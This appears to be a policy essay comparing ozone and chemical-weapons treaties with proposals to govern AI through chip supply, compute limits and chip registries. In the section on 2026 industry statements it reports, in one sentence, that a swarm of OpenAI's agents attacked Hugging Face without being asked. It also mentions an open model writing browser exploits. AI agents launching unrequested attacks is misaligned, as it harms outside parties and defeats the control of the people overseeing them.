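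It is harder for Sunstein to explain why the United States did not act alone when it could have. It banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and then set no further limit on production for almost a decade, although the harm per tonne had not changed. In the meantime, the scientific evidence changed, the agency was sued, and DuPont came to see its own interests differently. Britain and France also had populations vulnerable to skin cancer, but they resisted strict limits until late in the negotiations. A large national benefit seems to have made American leadership possible without determining its timing, and it explains the European position poorly.

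### Chemicals with few makers and different results

Methyl bromide is a test of whether having few producers is enough for a treaty to succeed. Farmers inject the gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Great Lakes Chemical and Albemarle in the United States and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel made most of the world's supply. The parties added it to the controlled list in 1992, and industrial countries were supposed to end most uses by 2005. But for that year the parties let the United States use about 9,500 tonnes under exemptions, more than a third of its 1991 use. Strawberry growers in California kept their exemption until 2016. Governments may still use unlimited amounts of methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods.

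The growers had better reasons to resist than refrigerator makers did. No single replacement worked in every soil, and they were competing with Mexican farms that had ten more years to switch. Exemptions were also easier to get for methyl bromide than for CFCs. A country that wanted to keep using CFCs had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it only had to show that growers had no feasible alternative and that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market. Methyl bromide's producers had less to gain from a switch than DuPont did, because many of the alternatives were other companies' pesticides, or methods such as steaming the soil.

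Great Lakes also made halons, which are used to extinguish fires, and industrial countries stopped producing them in 1994. DeSombre attributes the easy transition partly to a plentiful supply of recycled halon, some of it from large computer rooms that were closing down. Experts from oil and gas companies who sat on the treaty's advisory panels also changed how their own firms fought fires. Halons and methyl bromide both had few producers, including Great Lakes, so differences between their users are the most plausible explanation for the gap of more than a decade between their phase-outs.

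Declared CFC production ended even after it had spread to dozens of plants in China. This spread mostly made the phase-out more expensive and added work. By early 1999, rich countries had paid more than $847 million into the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which had approved nearly 3,000 projects.

Concentrated production could also make a phase-out more expensive. China made 90 per cent of the world's halons by 1999, and DeSombre argues that such shares gave developing countries more power to demand compensation. In 1996, China had asked the Fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others, and the Executive Committee later barred such payments. A dominant producer can lead its industry out of a market, as DuPont did, but it can also hold out for more money.

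### Few sites and many sites under the Convention

The Convention's inspection rates seem to support the argument from numbers, since the few Schedule 1 facilities are inspected far more often than the many OCPFs. The OPCW visits each Schedule 1 facility once in two and a half years. To visit every OCPF that often, it would need almost 1,800 visits a year. At eight inspector-days each, those visits alone would take more than six times the inspector-days it used for all its industry inspections in 2024.

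But the number of sites only partly explains how often each one is inspected. Schedule 3 has 374 sites open to inspection, about 1.6 times as many as Schedule 2's 229, yet inspectors visit a Schedule 2 site about eight times as often as a Schedule 3 site. Governments chose that difference when they ranked the chemicals by danger.

A small number of sites has not prevented disagreement either. Under the Convention, countries converted 23 former weapons plants to civilian production, and inspectors had extensive access to each for ten years. The parties then had to decide what checks should continue, and Russia wanted none. In 2012 they settled on at least one more inspection of each plant and five more years of monitoring.

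None of this shows that closer inspection makes Schedule 1 facilities more likely to comply. No inspection is known to have caught either an OCPF or a declared Schedule 1 facility making weapons.

### What two cases can support

The treaties differ in so many ways besides the number of producers that comparing them directly proves little. The Montreal Protocol phased out an industry's product and helped its largest producers sell a substitute, while the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly required companies to file declarations and accept occasional inspections. The treaties also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories cheat, because the damage depends on total emissions, but a government that breaks the ban on chemical weapons even once can kill many people in a town.

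The number of actors matters much more for a treaty that cannot tolerate a single violation. Suppose that each actor has a 1 per cent chance of cheating, independently of the others. If all are the same size, on average about 1 per cent of production escapes the limits, whether there are 12 actors or 5,000, and the Montreal Protocol could tolerate that. But the chance that at least one actor cheats is 11 per cent with 12 actors, 87 per cent with 200, and nearly 100 per cent with 5,000. For the Convention, most of the relevant actors have been governments with a motive to use poison, and there have been few of those, although there are thousands of chemical plants.

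Methyl bromide shows that a small number of producers does not guarantee a quick phase-out, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can cover thousands of sites if governments accept long gaps between visits. Inspections can also stop when only two governments have to agree. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, had only two parties, the United States and Russia. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

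Wasil and colleagues also conclude that verification is essential. They contrast the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, until defectors exposed it. This is reasonable evidence that a promise without verification is not enough, but weaker evidence for routine industry inspections, because Syria also hid a programme under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them.

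The safest conclusion seems to be that having more producers raises a treaty's costs, because this happened under both treaties and follows from simple arithmetic. There were more closures to pay for, and with more sites to cover, inspectors could visit each one less often. The size of the effect on compliance is unknown, because neither treaty ever had to make thousands of producers give up something profitable.

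## How many producers AI has and how fast they are multiplying

The number of AI producers depends heavily on the stage of the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that chip factories need to print circuits on the most advanced chips. At the other end, probably thousands of firms adapt AI models that other companies have published.

Chip factories make processors designed by other companies and pair them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Data-centre owners buy the finished chips by the tens of thousands, and developers use them to train models.

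| Stage | Number of producers | Main producers | Biggest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | ASML (Netherlands) | When China's prototype will work |
| Advanced processors | 1 with about 90% of the market | TSMC (Taiwan) | How many AI chips China can make without EUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | How soon Chinese makers will catch up |
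| AI chip design | 5 large designers | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Output of smaller Chinese designers |
| Data-centre ownership | 5 with 71% of compute | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle (US) | Chinese and government holdings |
| Frontier development | 5 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI (US) | Whether the best Chinese developers belong here |
| Open-weight development | About 10 | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba (China); Mistral (France); several US firms | Companies start and stop publishing weights |
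| Adapting published models | Unknown, probably thousands | Firms of every size | Nobody has to register |

Chip production is far more concentrated than CFC production was before the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity in the mid-1970s, while TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three of TSMC's plants can run.

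Ownership of the chips is also becoming more concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies in the table owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. These figures leave out some owners and convert different chips to a common unit by their top speed, which is only a rough guide to a chip's usefulness.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five frontier developers was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.6 million. The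 order is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

### What is missing for China

Those estimates cover only American developers. They omit ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which also has enough hardware for large-scale training. Chinese firms' holdings are hard to estimate because the firms also obtain smuggled chips and rent compute abroad. The American trade association that counted CFC makers in 1981 had a similar problem when it put China's output at zero.

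China cannot buy EUV machines from ASML, so its companies are trying to build their own. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, exhibited a prototype EUV light source, about 90 per cent of it made from Chinese parts. The company claims an output of just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need roughly 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that Langdao probably measured the light where it is produced, whereas ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost. The company did not switch the device on at the exhibition and expects to bring it to market in three to five years.

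A light source is only one part of an EUV machine. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* describes a separate state-backed project in Shenzhen, where a team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype of the whole machine in early 2025. The prototype produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. The Chinese government wants it to make one by 2028, but people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic. Some South Korean specialists doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within ten years. ASML and its partners spent more than 20 years on the light source alone.

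### Frontier developers and developers that reach a fixed level

People who say that AI developers are multiplying may mean that more companies are training models close to the best of the day, a standard that rises every year. Or they may mean that more companies can reach some fixed level of capability, such as finding and exploiting security holes in software. Because chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the number of companies that can reach a fixed level may grow quickly even if the number at the frontier stays small.

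In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used Epoch's database of notable models to count those trained with more than a fixed amount of compute and, separately, those trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model of the time.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10²³ FLOP | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 |

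The number above 10²³ FLOP grew 27-fold in three years, while the number near the frontier rose and then fell. The 27-fold figure probably understates the growth, because the database includes only models that are widely cited, widely used, expensive or otherwise important. With a broader search, Epoch AI found more than 40 models above 10²³ FLOP released in 2023.

The number of producers near the frontier stays small because of the cost. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. The company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times as much as in 2025.

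Kumar and Manning connect the number of frontier developers to how the world's training compute is divided. If the largest training run of the year uses half of all training compute, at most two developers can carry out a run that size, while up to 20 can if it uses a twentieth. In the years they studied, the largest run's share was mostly between a tenth and a half.

### Forecasts of model numbers

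Kumar and Manning project total training compute to 2028 and divide it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from spending on the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. The ranges in brackets below are 90 per cent intervals for Kumar and Manning, and low and high scenarios for Epoch.

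| | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) | |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) | |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch) | 30 (10–80) | | 235 (61–528) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest (Kumar and Manning) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) | |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest (Epoch) | | | 11 (3–56) |

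In both forecasts, the number above a fixed threshold rises quickly while the number near the frontier stays roughly level. Their figures for the end of 2026 are close, but this is weak confirmation because both extrapolate from the same database. In Epoch's low scenario, disappointing progress leaves only one or two developers willing to pay for the largest training runs. Its high scenario assumes an investment boom, with a trillion-dollar cluster of chips by 2030.

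Some evidence suggests that the forecasts for 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union applies extra rules, are on track. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that 32 new models will pass that level in 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably do so within months.

These are forecasts of the number of models, though, and one developer may release several. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 came from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, the French firm Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. At the same ratio of models to developers, 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP would mean about 30 developers by the end of 2028. The real number will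 probably be lower, since established developers keep releasing new models.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not among the 12 because their models used less compute than the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Their models still perform well. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out five months earlier, scored 150 with perhaps 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with almost 90 times as much. Epoch calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so these ratios could be well off.

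### How fast a capability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. Some estimates put the yearly drop in required compute at a factor of about 3, and others at 16 or more.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. In two years, it will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, or about 4 × 10²³ if it falls 16-fold a year. The table also includes a developer that stays at the frontier, where training compute grows 4.6-fold a year in Epoch's middle scenario. The costs are based on an H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and rents for $2.50 an hour, so the original run costs about $170 million.

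| | FLOP in one year | FLOP in two years | Cost of the run in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability, 3 times a year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $19 million |
| Same capability, 16 times a year | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | $0.7 million |
| Staying at the frontier | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | $3.7 billion |

Many governments and large companies could pay for a $19 million run, and many universities could pay for one costing $0.7 million. By mid-2025, only about a dozen developers had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³. There could therefore be dozens of capable developers or hundreds, depending on which estimate is used. However, the costs in the table cover only the final training run, and developers usually spend more on the experiments before it.

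The estimates conflict partly because they measure different things. Figures near 3 come from studies of how well models predict text. Higher figures tend to come from finding the cheapest model that reaches a given test score, which also counts gains from copying better models and from training specifically for the test. Some improvements also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a small developer may not get the savings measured at the frontier. The higher figures seem more relevant to a company that wants one skill and can copy from others, and the lower ones to a company that has to work everything out for itself.

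### Copying from better models

One way to copy a strong model is distillation, in which a developer sends that model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model learns from worked solutions produced by a model that somebody else paid to develop.

Distillation does not take much data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers.

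The results of distillation depend on the skill tested and the size of the new model. R1 scored 97 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and 72 per cent on difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 and 62 per cent on the same tests. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 per cent in science. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.

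Epoch concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold but probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The developer still has to build the systems that let a model learn by trial and error. And it can distil only the models it can access, so it will have less to distil if frontier developers keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

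Published weights save far more, because a firm that downloads them pays nothing for the original training. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A firm can adapt such a model with a small fraction of the compute that Moonshot used to train it.

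Running Kimi K3 requires enough memory to hold its weights, which fill 1.4 terabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte. That takes at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips would have cost about $560,000 in 2025, at the price given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Renting them costs about $45 an hour at the rate used above, which even a small company can afford.

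Smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from at most a year earlier.

### How far open models lag behind

Once anyone publishes a capable model, everyone who can run it has its capabilities, so the number of developers that could have trained it matters much less. The delay between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore a better measure of spread than the number of open-weight developers.

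In October 2025 Epoch AI put this delay at three months, or 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The change is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

The delay also varies with the skill. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open models were about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. Private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, suggest that public tests understate the gap by almost half. The delay is probably four to eight months for most skills.

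Developers' own claims are less reliable. On 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts the release with a remark ten weeks earlier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But Kimi K3's results on general tests do not contradict him, and Epoch's later figure for cyber tasks is at the short end of his range.

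Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that open models have almost caught up with closed ones. These models used to come mostly from Meta and now come from China. They seem to have become more useful in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

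These models can also do harmful tasks. At the end of October 2026, Epoch reported a test on the Firefox web browser, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, used the published fixes to find the security holes they closed, and wrote working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

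### What is slowing the spread

Most of the evidence against rapid spread concerns the frontier. Using Epoch's data up to August 2026, Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China have nearly all of the estimated training compute for frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders. They also estimated that if both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

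Even the leading Chinese developers are short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese factories cannot easily make substitutes without EUV machines. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about what happens after that, when China may be making better chips.

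Electricity is another limit. When Epoch totaled the power its forecast training runs would need in 2030, the figures for the middle and high scenarios were unreasonably large, so it lowered its assumptions about investment. It expects shortages of power and chips to slow the growth of the largest training runs after 2030. That slowdown could give other developers time to catch up.

Companies can also stop publishing weights. In April 2026, Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as an online service, though it says it will eventually release open versions of its new models. Alibaba has been keeping more of its best models closed. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after DeepSeek's success. If most of the leading Chinese developers followed Alibaba, new capabilities would take longer to become public. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would still be available, because people who have already downloaded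 the weights can keep using and copying them.

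## Controlling AI through a few suppliers

An AI treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would need to limit something, preferably something that few companies make and inspectors can count. It could limit training runs, which would burden frontier developers, or chips, which would burden companies such as TSMC and Nvidia.

### Developers or chip makers

Limits on developers target the harm more directly. Ideally governments would restrict what a model can do, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty therefore restricts training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the upper limit.

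Limiting AI developers alone can miss new ones, because anyone with enough chips can become a developer. Similarly, China's regulators monitored about 50 legal makers of ozone-depleting substances while illegal ones started up elsewhere. Tracking AI chips, which very few companies supply, would help governments notice new developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while sensitive nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 worldwide.

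Chips are a poor proxy for harm, because TSMC cannot tell whether a chip will be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. But AI chips are easy to distinguish from others by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Belfield estimates that the most advanced ones make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them need not affect phones or cars.

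### Two proposals for controlling chips

The chip-monitoring article in Scher and colleagues' draft would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Monitoring would begin where companies make the processors and memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

Parties could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues propose the stricter rule for equipment because chips usually last only a few years, while a country that bought the equipment and then left the treaty could keep making chips for many more. Officials would normally refuse sales of chips or equipment to non-parties.

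The Council could also cap annual production of AI chips, so that no party could build up a surplus before leaving. This cap is the nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's limits, but it is optional, and the draft relies mainly on limits on training.

A separate article would require each party to find every existing cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. Parties would also have to submit a register of these chips, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within their own borders.

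Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates any treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require less of its members. It copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against exporting nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. A new International AI Agency would check whether each country regulates its frontier developers properly. Members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed the check, but those that passed could keep buying chips and training larger models.

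The agreement would begin with a registry of who owns each advanced chip, from manufacture to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, each company in the supply chain would be responsible for a chip until it recorded the chip's transfer to the next company, and auditors would make random checks.

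Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part at first, because the key suppliers are based there. Belfield expects the AI agency to start without China, and admits that the chip agreement could encourage smuggling and seem to divide countries unfairly into those that may have advanced AI and those that may not. He argues that American export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

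### Counting chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries with nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping that inspectors use to check that no uranium or plutonium has gone missing. Like nuclear material, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

The Montreal Protocol calculates consumption as production plus imports minus exports. For chips, the formula also has to include those a country already has and those it retires:

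closing stock = opening stock + made + imported − exported − retired

A treaty would measure chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two, much as the Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by its ozone depletion potential. The treaty could, for example, halve a country's supply of new chips in the second year and end it in the third.

| Thousand H100-equivalents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
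|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| Made | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| Imported | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Exported | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Retired | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Closing stock | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Consumption by the Montreal formula | 400 | 200 | 0 |

Consumption falls to zero, but the country has as many chips at the end of the third year as it had at the end of the first. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 160 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of them could do the same the next year. CFC-11 can also stay in foam for decades, but each tonne damages the ozone layer only once.

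An obvious way for an owner to cheat would be to report working chips as broken and move them to a secret data centre, much as smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a broken chip counts as working until officials certify that it has been destroyed.

The formula also does not count chips that a company rents abroad, because they never enter the company's country. In both proposals, these chips would be in a country that has accepted checks, and Scher and colleagues add that parties could stop renting chips to non-parties.

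Small errors in counting AI chips would matter far more than errors in the CFC figures did, where being off by 1 per cent meant roughly 1 per cent more damage. The five frontier developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If 1 per cent of those went missing, somebody who collected them in one data centre could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks.

Belfield disagrees with Scher and colleagues about how much old chips matter, but both are right about the treaties they propose. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive, so withholding new chips is enough to keep a country away from the frontier. This holds under his agreement, which would let compliant countries keep buying better chips. Scher and colleagues' treaty would stop progress at the frontier, so old chips would remain good enough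 to break the rules. They want to locate the existing stock because it is already large enough to train dangerous models.

Better training methods would also make a fixed stock of chips more dangerous over time, whereas the ozone depletion potential of CFC-12 stays the same. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, their limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much compute as about two years of average progress.

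Their draft therefore bans much research on better training methods, which goes well beyond anything in the Montreal Protocol. They think enforcement is possible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But researchers can carry ideas across borders, so the research ban may be the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

### What AI companies said about limits in 2026

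*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for developers to slow down. One reason was that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was that, without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier developers.

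Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wanted government support for the second because agreements between competitors may break the law.

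OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and said his company would accept such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

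Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, legally non-binding agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legal speed limits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

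Amodei's position resembles that of DuPont in 1986, when it supported a cap without a phase-out. Like DuPont, Amodei does not want limits to make his company lose its market position. He argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both also cited new evidence. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

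In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the company asking for a slower race is the one winning it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Investors do not seem to have expected the limits to hurt Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November announcement (Parekh, citing Reuters), though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

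Most of these commitments also concern how developers train and test models, whereas the two treaty proposals depend heavily on chip suppliers. Nvidia signed the accord, but it makes money by selling more chips. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's support for tighter export controls with the positions of Nvidia and Microsoft. A cap on chips could benefit a developer that already had plenty, but it would reduce Nvidia's revenue unless prices rose enough to compensate.

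### What could AI companies sell instead?

DuPont had a replacement for CFCs to sell. The best candidate for a similar replacement in AI is a model that independent evaluators have verified as safe. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) argues that substitutes for CFCs became practical once regulation had made CFCs unmarketable. If the law allowed banks, hospitals and governments to buy only verified models, AI developers would have a reason to learn how to make them. Large developers could afford the testing more easily than small ones, so they could expect less competition, as DuPont did with HFCs.

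Amodei believes a milder version of this already happens. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also objects that a company that has to stay ahead to set an example encourages its competitors to develop AI faster.

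Chip companies might have a better substitute, because engineers could build chips that report their location or reveal whether they are training a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features secure enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. If a treaty then required these features, companies would have to replace or modify millions of chips. Nvidia's position would be closer to DuPont's, because the new chips would do the same work as the old ones and Nvidia could profit from selling them.

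A refrigerator filled with HFC-134a keeps food as cold as one filled with CFC-12. The argument that AI developers could have no similar substitute is that customers buy models for their abilities, and some of those abilities make the models dangerous. For example, a model that finds security holes for a bank can also find them for a thief, and a developer can't remove that ability without making the product worse for the bank.

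Verification is also much less advanced than toxicity testing was in 1987. Laboratories then knew how to test chemicals, even though DuPont did not know which ones would pass. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and that users can still get around developers' safeguards fairly easily.

Verified models could plausibly be a substitute under rules about safeguards, since evaluators can at least try to break them. They would help much less under a limit on capability, which would forbid the better models customers are waiting for. Developers' main compensation would then be less competition. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, and the models' owners would face no new rivals. But many of those models have open weights, which would keep prices down,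 and selling existing models for longer is not the reason OpenAI is spending about $50 billion on compute this year.

### Trade bans and payments

Members of an AI treaty could withhold chips, chip-making equipment, rented compute or the best models from countries outside it. This would give a country such as Saudi Arabia, which imports its advanced chips, a strong reason to join. The threat is weaker against China, which can make some of its own chips, just as it could make CFCs before it joined the Montreal Protocol.

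The United States has also used much of this leverage already. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy moved from preventing the misuse of AI in general to slowing China's progress, with sweeping export controls from October 2022. A trade ban persuades a country to join a treaty only if joining ends the ban, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. But Anthropic credits the controls with protecting the democracies' lead in compute, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking coordination with China. If China expected the controls to stay whatever it signed, joining would do little to improve its access to chips.

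China's state-run Global Times called the first essay's plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to sharing chips only among trusted partners because a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people both inside and outside the coalition.

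Payments made in compute would have to be much larger than those for CFCs. The Multilateral Fund may need $1.2–1.7 billion for 2027–29. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 38,000 to 54,000 H100s, or 2 to 3 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A share of those chips might satisfy a government that wanted AI for its hospitals and universities, but it would not satisfy one that wanted to build frontier models.

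Because AI has military value, a country that limits it gives up even more. A country that closed a CFC plant lost profits, which it could estimate, but its army was no weaker. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

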